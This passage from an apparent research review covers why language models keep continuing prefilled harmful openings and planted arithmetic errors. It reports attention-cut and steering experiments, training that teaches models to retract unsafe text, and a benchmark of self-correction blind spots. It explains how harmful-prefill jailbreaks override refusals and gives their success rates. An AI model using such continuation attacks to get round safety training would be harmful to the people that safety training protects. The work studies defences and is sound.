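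Kwon attributes this success to restoring a full, many-dimensional state instead of a single direction. But $d$ is one vector, so adding it also changes the state along only one direction. The more important difference is probably that the harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests, while $d$ separates refusing from complying. This fits with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in chat models to one direction. The refusing average comes from tokens where the model is already writing a refusal, so adding $d$ may partly just make those words more likely. That can't be the whole effect, because the harmless requests would then have drawn many more refusals.

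### Cutting attention to the inserted words

The inserted words might do all their work at once, by determining the first token the model generates, or the model might keep looking back at them. Kwon tested the second possibility by blocking attention. An attention head gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The cut adds a factor $c_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{c_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_i c_i\, e^{s_i}}$$

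Normally every $c_j$ is 1. Setting it to 0 for the inserted words stops later tokens from attending to them, and the remaining weights increase to make up the difference. In the bookshop example, the tokens after "The murderer turns out to be" could still draw on the customer's question and on each other, but no longer directly on the inserted words. Kwon did this in every layer and head for the early part of the reply. It can't affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token at the last inserted word. The experiment therefore tests how the opening continues to influence the reply, but not how that influence begins.

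Blocking attention to anything might disturb a reply, so the control blocks the same amount of attention to tokens in the user's prompt, matched separately for each request. Blocking attention to the inserted words raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% under the control. Applying the same block later in the reply gave a refusal rate of 4%, about the same as with no block. On harmless requests, refusals rose only from 0% to 4%. Results for Phi-3-mini were nearly the same, with 25% refusals after the block and 1% under the control.

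About three quarters of the replies still contained no refusal. Some of this is expected because the cut doesn't affect the first generated token, and later tokens can still draw on that token. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, a larger change than the rise in refusals, and stayed at 50% under the control. A program scored the content by looking for step-by-step instructions. It misses some harmful prose, so the changes in these percentages are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

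### The same cut in a base model

There are two ways to explain why the cut helps. The inserted words may suppress a refusal mechanism that safety training has built, so cutting them off lets that mechanism work again. Or the model may simply be continuing the inserted words as it would continue any text. Once it can no longer access them, the continuation breaks down, and a chat model defaults to refusing.

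Both explanations predict that the cut will increase refusals in a chat model. They differ for a base model, which should have no trained refusal mechanism to suppress. The cut should reduce the base model's harmful content if the opening works through ordinary continuation, but leave it roughly unchanged if suppression is the whole explanation. Kwon tested the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, measuring harmful content because these models rarely refuse.

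| Replies with harmful content (%) | No cut | Early cut | Matched control | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51 | 18 | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64 | 25 | 64 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68 | 30 | 66 | 68 |

The base models depended on the inserted words in the same way. The cut removed about 65% of the harmful content in the chat model, 61% in the small base model and 56% in the larger one. If safety training had added a large suppression effect on top of ordinary continuation, we would expect a bigger difference between the chat model and the base models. The comparison is rough because the base models received the requests as plain text and the chat model received them in its chat format.

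Kwon found the same dependence in the model's MLPs. An MLP is the feed-forward block that each layer has in addition to attention, and it processes each token separately. Undoing the change that the inserted words cause in the MLPs lowered harmful content in the small base model from 68% to 48%. A random change of the same size lowered it by only about 4 percentage points.

On this reading, the model keeps following the harmful opening because it ordinarily continues the text it is given, and safety training determines only what happens when it stops following that opening. At that point, the chat model tends to refuse, while the base model drifts off topic.

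A small part of the effect does seem specific to safety training. When the cut makes the compliant continuation less probable, the lost probability has to go to other tokens. Kwon measured the share that goes to words that begin refusals:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probability gained by refusal words}}{\text{probability lost by the compliant continuation}}$$

In the chat model, 24% of the probability lost by the compliant continuation went to refusal words, compared with 3% in the base model. The compliant continuation lost only 5.6 percentage points in the chat model and 17 in the base model, so refusal words gained about 1.3 points and 0.5 points respectively. Safety training makes refusal more likely, but only slightly at this stage of the reply. Kwon can't say whether this is a suppressed mechanism coming back or just a tendency to refuse when nothing else is more likely.

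### How far the base-model test can be trusted

Base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of them, including an earlier Qwen model, removing the refusal direction almost eliminated these refusals. Arditi and colleagues also found that this direction already responds to harmful prompts in base models. Training data is one likely source of the refusals. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pre-training text and to write some of it.

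So the opening could be suppressing a weak refusal mechanism in the base model too. But if that explained the drop in harmful content, much of the lost probability should have gone to refusal words, and only 3% did. Repeating the test on a model trained before chat assistants became common would help, but it might not remove the problem completely. LLaMA 1 7B is such a model, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests that Kissane and colleagues gave it.

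A more serious gap is that nobody has tested what happens when attention to a harmless opening is blocked. If a harmful opening shapes the reply through ordinary continuation, blocking attention to the first words of a recipe should derail the recipe too. On harmless requests, Kwon counted only refusals and did not check whether the replies kept to their openings. The matched control doesn't fill this gap, because its tokens lie further back in the prompt, while the inserted words are the most recent text when the reply begins. Blocking attention to any recent words might derail a reply, whether or not those words express agreement.

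One of Kwon's side experiments does support the continuation reading. When the inserted opening was a promise to write a poem, replies to harmful requests contained no harmful instructions and almost no refusals. The requests were as harmful as before, but the model rarely went back to refuse them once its reply had started on something else.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter chat model are less clear. The opening had a weaker effect on this model, and 24% of replies were refusals even without a cut. Cutting attention to the inserted words did not increase refusals, which were at 20%, but it reduced harmful content from 16% to zero. Under the control, harmful content was 23%. The late cut also reduced harmful content, to 4%, so the effect was not clearly confined to the early tokens. Kwon says that whether refusal is the fallback depends on the model. These numbers are compatible with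 that, but it means the theory can't yet predict when removing the opening's influence will produce a refusal.

All these experiments come from one researcher, and the full set covers only two models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, the opening reduced refusals from 100% to 15%, but Kwon did not repeat the attention cut there. The interventions' effects are also partial and somewhat fragile. Most runs always chose the most probable next token. When Kwon sampled tokens at random instead, the share of refusals restored by the harm direction fell from 50% to 21%.

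### Evidence from other methods

Deng and colleagues reached a similar view by studying individual attention heads. Their attack takes an instruction that invites the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's turn to just after it. Their defence strengthens the safety heads and counteracts the continuation heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this lowered the attack's success rate on one test set from 68% to 7%, while applying the same procedure to random heads left it at 67%. This partly answers the worry that they had defined the heads by the effect they wanted to explain.

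Deng and colleagues also tested what the safety heads do by asking models to judge whether requests were harmful, with the answers reversed so that a model had to give a word of acceptance to report harm. When they switched off the safety heads, the share of harmful requests that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat recognised fell from 89% to 51.5%, while the Qwen model's share stayed at 97.1%. The Qwen heads therefore seem to help the model refuse harmful requests rather than recognise them, which fits Kwon's results on the same model family. In Llama the two functions may be harder to separate.

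By contrast, Kwon switched off each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads, one at a time, and the model still refused every request. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Kwon ran this test without a harmful opening, when the model refused everything, so a slightly weaker tendency to refuse might not show. Deng and colleagues tested attention heads under attack, when a small change could affect whether the model refused.

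If models are just continuing text, sentence structure should affect when they refuse. Kim, Park and Choi, in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found that models given an unfinished harmful sentence systematically delay refusing until the sentence ends. The tendency to continue text can also reinforce a refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where someone asked the model Haiku how to detect a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out letter by letter. Haiku began to refuse and then said that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives, which nobody had asked for. The researchers traced the word "creating" partly to the refusal already under way. They present the result as informal, and it rests on a handful of prompts.

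### A matching experiment on arithmetic

None of these studies tested planted reasoning errors. If models continue a harmful opening because they tend to continue whatever text came before, they should also stick with "24 × 7 = 158" in the museum-ticket sum. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports a partly similar result, in which models registered a false claim in a user's request but did not correct it when the request was for some other task. But the claim was in the user's turn, so the result doesn't show what happens when the mistake is in the model's own reasoning.

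The experiment can't be copied exactly with corrupted reasoning, because the mistake first appears in the inserted text, whereas the harm is already in the request. A probe at the end of the ticket question would therefore have no mistake to detect. The closest equivalent would be to probe there for the correct total. The inserted line comes later, so it could not affect the result.

Small models may also be poor at noticing the mistake. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave models short worked sums, each in a correct and an incorrect version. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct judged both versions correctly in about 60% of pairs, and Phi-3-mini in about 89%. The models relied on "consistency heads", which check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. They do this in the middle layers, before the model has fully worked out the answer in the higher ones.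 A failure to correct "158" could therefore mean the model never detected the mistake, so Phi-3-mini would be the better choice of Kwon's two main models.

The experiment would start with problems that the model reliably solves and insert either the wrong product or the right one. The experimenter would then block attention to the inserted line, with a matched control as before, and sort the continuations, as Jia and Mu did, by whether they follow the error, correct it in words or bypass it. The error should always come at the same step because its position can affect accuracy. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 51.69%, while one in the second step lowered it by 14.64%.

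A more informative test would first find the heads where blocking attention to a harmful opening most reduces the harmful content that follows, then block only those heads on the planted errors and compare the result with blocking the same number of other heads. Blocking every head would prove little, because a model that can't attend to "158" can't copy it. If blocking the selected heads made the model follow the error less often, in both its base and chat versions, the same heads would explain at least part of why models continue harmful openings and follow planted errors. If the model stopped following the error but still didn't reach £180, recalculating would be a separate ability, as the third hypothesis predicts.

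Kwon's transplant could test more directly how a model recovers. Adding the refusing vector $d$ to the ticket sum might make the model correct the product, or it might make it decline to do the sum. The reverse test would add the critique vector, a direction linked to error correction in reasoning models, after a harmful opening and count the refusals. The experimenter could also change the direction that represents whose turn the text belongs to, to see whether the model's tendency to continue the text depends on its being in the model's own turn.

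## Teaching a model to retract its own unsafe text

A late refusal leaves harmful text in the reply, but if the model marks that text as withdrawn, software can delete it before anyone reads it. Since 2024, researchers have trained models first to withdraw a whole reply, then to withdraw only the unsafe part, and most recently to abandon unsafe reasoning before starting the reply. The unsafe text used in this training has increasingly come from the model itself.

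### A token that discards the reply

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a special reset token. When the model produces it, the software throws away everything before it and shows the user only what follows. If the bookshop assistant wrote "Of course! The murderer turns out to be", produced the reset token and then explained that it doesn't reveal endings, the customer would see only the explanation.

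The discarded words stay in the model's context, where they can help it write a safer replacement. The mistake, the reset token and the new reply form one ordinary string of text. Standard training techniques can handle this string because the method assumes at most one reset per reply.

The first stage is fine-tuning. Each example has a harmful request $x$, a safe reply $y^+$ and an unsafe reply $y^-$. Zhang and colleagues cut $y^-$ at random points until a safety classifier judged the resulting fragment $u$ to be unsafe. The model should learn to reset early, but not before there is something to object to. It then minimises

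$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{reset} \oplus y^+ \mid x, u)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. As in the safety recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, the harmful fragment serves only as context.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In one kind of pair, the unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe reply beats the full unsafe reply. If $v$ is the rest of the unsafe reply after $u$, training increases the difference

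$$\log \pi(u \oplus \text{reset} \oplus y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(u \oplus v \mid x) = \log \pi(\text{reset} \oplus y^+ \mid x, u) - \log \pi(v \mid x, u).$$

The probability of $u$ cancels, so this pair teaches the model what to do after an unsafe start, but not to avoid one. In the other kind of pair, the preferred reply is safe, and the rejected one starts safely, resets and then turns unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B and tested them on 1,033 harmful requests, with and without a harmful prefill.

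| Unsafe replies (%) | Llama, no prefill | Llama, prefill | Gemma, no prefill | Gemma, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no reset token | 5.3 | 85.6 | 10.6 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8 | 25.2 | 9.0 | 22.7 |
| Both stages, no reset token | 5.2 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| Both stages with resets | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 11.6 |

After both training stages, Llama reset in 98.9% of the prefilled replies. It also reset in 49.9% of replies without a prefill, although the comparison model answered only 5.2% of those requests unsafely. Many of these resets must have followed harmless text. In one published example, the model refuses, resets and refuses again. The preference pairs do little to discourage unnecessary resets, because they penalise them only when the new reply is unsafe.

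The training had little effect on helpfulness. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of ten, Llama rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. Zhang and colleagues didn't test recovery from mathematical or logical errors, which they suggest models may find harder to recognise than unsafe text.

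The protection also depends on the software that hides the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read what came before the reset.

### Retracting only the offending part

Discarding the whole reply is wasteful when the problem is small. If the bookshop assistant wrote two pages about a novel and named the murderer in one sentence, a reset would delete both pages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a token naming the type of violation, followed by a command to go back a given number of tokens. The software deletes that many tokens from the user's view, then shows what the model writes next. The model can still see the deleted words, as it can with the reset token.

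Training again begins with fine-tuning. Sel and colleagues took good answers written by the model they were training and inserted harmful passages where they fitted the context. Because they had the original answer, they knew exactly how much to delete and how the text should continue. They made 300,000 such examples.

The model then writes its own replies, and another language model, the critic, looks for violations. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards:

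| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean reply and retracted nothing | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and didn't retract it | −1 |
| Retracted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Retracted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, this scheme always penalises an unnecessary retraction. But a violation followed by a good correction gets the same reward as a reply with no violation. If the model always retracts its violations and then continues well with probability $q$, its expected reward after a violation is $q - 0.2(1-q)$. At $q = 0.95$ that is 0.94, just below the 1 for a clean reply. The reward therefore does little to discourage violations that the model can reliably correct.

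Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The original models gave harmful replies to between 24% and 28% of the requests, and the fully trained models to 1% or 2%. In one model, blocking the retraction tokens raised the rate from 1% to 18%, compared with the original 24%. Most of the improvement therefore came from retracting harmful text, although blocking the tokens also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for.

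The training barely changed scores on ordinary mathematics. Gemma 2 9B went from 66.4% to 66.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 35.4% to 35.6% on the harder MATH benchmark. Llama 3 8B's scores changed just as little. These tests measure whether the model can still solve problems from the beginning. Sel and colleagues didn't plant errors in the working to see whether the trained model would retract them, although the command to go back a few tokens would be well suited to correcting a wrong line of arithmetic. They also report no test of overrefusal.

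### Turning back during reasoning

*Self-ReSET* trains reasoning models to recover within the chain of thought without deleting any text, starting from the points where their own reasoning went wrong.

As the model works on a training request, a guard model labels each token of its reasoning as safe or unsafe. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first one and stores the request with everything up to that point. The store holds 256 of these prefixes and drops the oldest first, so they reflect the model's current mistakes. Training, which uses a variant of GRPO, then restarts the model from stored prefixes and generates 16 continuations for each. For a harmful request, a continuation gets a reward of 1 if the final reply is safe and 0 otherwise. For a harmless request, the reply must also not be a refusal.

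On 2,935 test prefixes, the guard model was right 94.2% of the time when it labeled one unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe ones, about a third of the total. The store may therefore contain few of the subtler failures.

The experiments used 3,000 requests, half of them harmful, and three models. One was Qwen3-8B, and the other two were a Qwen-based model and a Llama-based model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. On WildJailbreak, whose requests disguise their harmful purpose, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's share of safe replies rose from 48.1% to 91.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same requests without stored prefixes reached 70.5%.

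A second test inserted unsafe reasoning of different lengths. It included the method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on unsafe reasoning prepared in advance.

| Safe replies after 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning / after the whole trace (%) | DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
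| Before training | 13.7 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 13.0 | 7.5 / 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no prefixes | 31.3 / 11.5 | 52.8 / 22.0 | 56.6 / 40.6 |
| Prefixes prepared in advance | 38.9 / 14.5 | 72.4 / 40.7 | 60.4 / 40.6 |
| Prefixes from the model's current mistakes | 74.8 / 39.7 | 82.1 / 63.4 | 87.7 / 81.1 |

Recovery still becomes less likely as the unsafe reasoning gets longer, though the drop is very small for Qwen3-8B. The paper describes the test prefixes as the model's own. However, the percentages in each column are all consistent with a single number of prefixes, such as 131 for DeepSeek-Qwen, so the four versions of each model probably continued the same text, which at most one of them could have written.

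The models stayed helpful on ordinary tasks after the training. The share of harmless XSTest requests they answered rose from 91.2% to 96.4% for DeepSeek-Qwen and from 96.4% to 98.4% for DeepSeek-Llama, but fell from 98.8% to 96.4% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 difficult math problems, changed by at most 0.3 points.

All three models improved by 1.0 to 2.7 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students. The paper infers that the training teaches a general way of correcting a line of thought, which also benefits reasoning. That would support a shared recovery mechanism, but the evidence is weak. The competition has only 30 problems, and two of the three models got slightly worse on the 2025 AIME. For DeepSeek-Llama, reinforcement learning without any prefixes produced most of the 2024 gain. More importantly, the models started each problem from scratch,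 and the paper doesn't test whether they recover more often from a planted error such as "24 × 7 = 158".

### Does it matter who wrote the unsafe text?

A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the text, not on who wrote it. Training a model on its own unsafe text can therefore teach it something that other unsafe text would not only if the texts differ, for instance in their wording, where they turn harmful or the requests that precede them. The argument for using the model's own text is that it covers the situations the model will get into.

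*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves that if training never evaluates a model on any continuation of a compliant opening, two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one prefix can change independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network, the same weights process every prefix, which is presumably why training on 50-token openings gave some protection against 100-token ones. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much training on a model's own text adds.

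In the reset-token experiments, Llama after fine-tuning alone reset in 66.7% of replies with a prefill but in only 0.2% of replies without one. The second figure is about two resets in 1,033 replies, about 50 of which were unsafe. The unsafe fragments in the training data came from an existing dataset, and the model had learned to withdraw openings supplied by someone else but hardly ever withdrew its own. The comparison isn't exact, because the requests that the model answers unsafely without a prefill may be those whose harm it recognises least well.

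Sel and colleagues found a similar split. After fine-tuning on inserted violations, the model gave harmful replies 3% to 6% of the time when someone inserted harmful text partway through the reply. Adding reinforcement learning on the model's own replies made no clear difference to that rate, which was then 3% to 7%. But on ordinary harmful requests, where any violation is the model's own, it reduced the rate from 14–17% to 1–2%. This would fit the idea that training on each kind of text mainly teaches recovery from that kind. However, the reinforcement learning stage also added rewards and more than twice as much computing time. A fair control would apply the same reinforcement learning to inserted violations.

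The comparison in *Self-ReSET* doesn't isolate authorship either, although it looks more direct. The prefixes prepared in advance for harmful requests came from the original DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, so for that model the comparison is between its old mistakes and its current ones. If a model learned most from text it had written, these prefixes should have helped DeepSeek-Qwen more than the other models. But their gain over reinforcement learning without prefixes was larger for DeepSeek-Llama at every length tested. The two methods also cut the reasoning at different places, and the store concentrates training on requests the model still fails on. Any of these differences could explain the large gap in the table.

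Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that it matters little which model wrote the unsafe reasoning. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on unsafe reasoning from a model in the Qwen family and another on unsafe reasoning from a model in the Llama family, and the results were nearly identical. But they did not train a version on Qwen3-4B's own unsafe reasoning, and both versions scored above 99% on the test with inserted reasoning, so that test could hardly have shown a difference.

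Two further studies compare training on a model's live output with training on fixed text. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes freely and is trained towards the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that has been given an extra safety instruction. Across five models, a combined score for safety and overrefusal averaged 74.5 after training on another model's safe replies, 85.7 after training on the model's own saved safe replies and 89.7 after training on its live output. Average reasoning scores followed the same order, at 63.8, 64.8 and 67.9, against 68.3 before any of this training. Live training also gave the best protection against harmful prefills at every model size. But the saved texts were safe demonstrations, so the study doesn't test whether it matters who wrote an unsafe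 prefix. The live version also used a different training objective, which may account for some of its advantage.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a similar method on models under attack. During training, the model answers a disguised harmful request while a frozen copy of it, which is given the plain request, guides the answer. After compliant openings of up to 16 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B refused more often with this live method than with one that trains on fixed refusals. The fixed method did better on Llama-3-8B, giving explicit refusals 16% of the time after eight tokens, compared with 6% for the live method. The live method also caused heavy overrefusal. Qwen answered 84% of XSTest's harmless requests before training and 31% afterwards, so some of its apparent recovery may be a general readiness to refuse. Neither this study nor that of Fu and colleagues tested recovery from planted mathematical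 errors.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues say that their causal claims still need a matched comparison with fixed text. Such an experiment would use the same requests, cut every piece of unsafe reasoning at the first unsafe token and train in the same way each time. Only the source of the reasoning would vary between the current model, a frozen earlier copy and a different model. The experiment would then test each trained model on unsafe reasoning from all three sources. If the current model's text worked best but the frozen copy's did no better than a different model's, the benefit would come from keeping up with the model's current mistakes rather than from the model having written the text.

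## The same mistake attributed to the user and to the model

Ken Tsui's Self-Correction Bench (2025, revised 2026) tests whether a model that leaves "24 × 7 = 158" uncorrected in its own reply could have corrected it. It puts the same wrong working in two places. In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the working. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the working. If the model reaches £180 in the first condition but not in the second, it had the knowledge to correct the mistake but didn't use it.

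The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 one-line slips, such as answering 3 to "1 + 1" or naming the wrong next letter of the alphabet. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school word problems. For each, a language model put one mistake into a correct solution and followed it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder problems with more realistic errors, taken from model-written solutions that people had graded step by step.

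Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that don't write a separate block of reasoning first. Another model judged whether each reply reached the right answer.

| Right answers, average of 14 models (%) | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

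The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's external accuracy that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{internal}}}{A_{\text{external}}}$$

$B$ averages 64.5% across the models and datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an extreme case. On GSM8K-SC, it reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was attributed to the user and 1.9% of the time when the same error was attributed to the model, so $B = 1 - 0.019/0.652 = 0.971$. After a short fine-tuning run, the two rates were 55.6% and 36.3%, so $B$ fell to $1 - 0.363/0.556 = 0.347$.

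Because $B$ is a ratio, it can fall when a model gets worse at correcting users, so the two accuracies are worth reading alongside it. In the Llama example, external accuracy dropped by almost ten points. If it had stayed at 0.652, the new blind spot would have been 0.443.

The gap also appears outside these datasets. Tsui found it on logic puzzles and in Claude Sonnet 4, where it ranged from 0.33 to 0.57. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, planted errors in conversations where an assistant uses software tools. The 12 models they tested reliably identified errors from the user but struggled with errors from the assistant. Users and assistants make different kinds of mistake in such conversations, though, so Tsui's comparison better isolates the effect of attribution.

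### Attribution or a fresh turn

Tsui's two conditions differ in more than attribution. After a user's error, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning. After an error in its own turn, the working often already includes an answer, and the most likely continuation is to stop. Re-inserting the start of the model's turn restored refusals after long harmful openings, so starting a new turn might be enough to explain the gap in arithmetic too.

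Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to isolating the effect of the label. They put a wrong claim among a model's own thoughts and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never named the arithmetic mistake when it appeared only in its own thoughts. It named the mistake in 60% of tasks when the claim also came as a user message and in 87% when it also came as a memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one kind of repetition significantly raised the rate at which the model named the mistake. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

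Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so as a control, Chen and colleagues repeated it inside the model's own thoughts. This raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by only 6.7 points. Labelling the repeated claim as a memory instead added another 46.7 points. Part of the benefit came from setting the claim apart, since plain brackets around it raised the rate from 16.7% to 33.3%.

These results come from only 30 tasks per setting, which Chen and colleagues selected because the model had failed to correct the claim before the audit request. The results also count only explicit corrections. Final answers changed by at most 17 points in either direction, and no change was significant, because the models often recalculated without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check a claim in their own thoughts but haven't learned to treat it as something they can name and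 reject. Their conclusion explains the explicit corrections well but doesn't explain Tsui's results, which count right answers.

Another of their tests does show a large effect on answers. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. The two tests used different tasks and instructions, which may explain why only one shows an effect on answers.

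Attribution can also matter when the experimenter states it in words. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model reconsidered a question with its earlier answer either visible or hidden. It tended to keep its answer when it could see it. But when told that the answer came from a different model, it changed its mind about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

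*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, by Pan, Fan and colleagues, reports that instruction-tuned models rely more on information from the user than on information from their own earlier turns. This seems to conflict with a blind spot for their own mistakes, because we might expect models that rely more on users to correct them less. The difference may lie in what the model can check. It can recalculate 24 × 7, but it has no independent way to settle a made-up fact about a person, so it may defer to the user.

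### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui also looked for an internal difference between the two conditions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He contrasted a model's activations on the user-turn and model-turn versions of GSM8K-SC to find a conversational-role direction, $r$, which points towards the model's state when the error is in its own turn. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the model recognises the words as its own.

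To steer the model, Tsui subtracted a multiple $s$ of this direction from the activations $h$ at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn:

$$h' = h - s\,r$$

The text stays the same, but the model's internal state moves towards the one a user's error would produce. The following results are for $s = 3$.

| Right answers (%) | No steering | Steered | Random direction | Error in the user's turn |
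|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 57.6 |

Steering beat the random direction significantly in every row except Qwen on SCLI5, where steering the opposite way helped just as much. The steering direction came from GSM8K-SC alone, so its success on the other two datasets shows that it isn't specific to one set of problems. For Llama on SCLI5, the random direction eliminated correction, so the unsteered rate of 13.6% is a better baseline there.

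The direction explains only part of the blind spot. On GSM8K-SC, steering at this strength closed 38% of the gap between the two conditions for Llama and 18% for Qwen. Stronger steering raised Qwen's accuracy to 60.8% but lowered Llama's on SCLI5 from 48.6% to 27.3%.

At the higher strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if the text so far had been a user's message. The direction may therefore represent the start of a new reply as much as the source of the error. The two conditions used to compute it differ in both respects, so the experiment doesn't separate them. A useful control would be to compute the direction from two conditions in which the model always starts a new turn and only the label on the earlier text changes.

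### What "Wait" does

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong working reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On PRM800K-SC, it raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 19.4% and Qwen's from 14.1% to 44.2%. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well on GSM8K-SC, where they brought average accuracy to about 61%, compared with 80% for "Wait".

If "Wait" worked by making the wrong working seem like a user's, it should move the activations in the same way as steering. Tsui tested this by measuring the change $\Delta$ that the word causes at layer 13 and projecting it onto $r$. In the units of the steering strength, the movement is

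$$s_{\text{Wait}} = -\frac{\Delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}.$$

The movement averaged 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Steering at a strength of 1 raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC only from 1.9% to 3.4%, so a movement of 0.09 can't explain much of the effect. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms activate correction, one tied to the conversational role and the other to words such as "Wait".

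This is good evidence that the model has two ways of starting a correction. It may still have only one way of finding the error, since both could lead to the same check in a later layer. So even within arithmetic, a single change that doesn't affect correction can't rule out a mechanism shared with refusal, because it may have missed the other way of starting a correction.

Any word added after a finished answer keeps the model from stopping, and that alone may explain some of the benefit. "Wait", "But" and "However" all signal that something is wrong, so comparing them with a neutral word such as "So" would help separate the two effects.

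Chen and colleagues dispute the importance of "Wait". When they repeated the wrong claim as a user message, adding "Wait" in front of it gave no advantage in 10 of 12 settings, and they conclude that the role matters and the word is incidental. But they put the word in the user's turn, where the role had already changed. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Tsui's second route, because Tsui's experiment put the word in the model's own turn and kept the role the same.

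Reasoning models often write "Wait" without help. QwQ-32B began 77% of its continuations on PRM800K-SC with it. These models have small blind spots, some of them slightly negative. Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off, using the same weights. After an error in its own turn, it averaged 11.7% correct answers with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the average to 86.8%, so the model was already able to correct the errors in that mode.

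Little is known about what makes a model write "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, compared a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with its base version and found a small set of internal features that make the word more or less likely. These features could be a starting point for tracing the second route, although they may not be the ones that detect mistakes.

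### Corrections learned from other subjects

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data with few replies that go wrong and then recover, much as Qi and colleagues explained shallow safety alignment.

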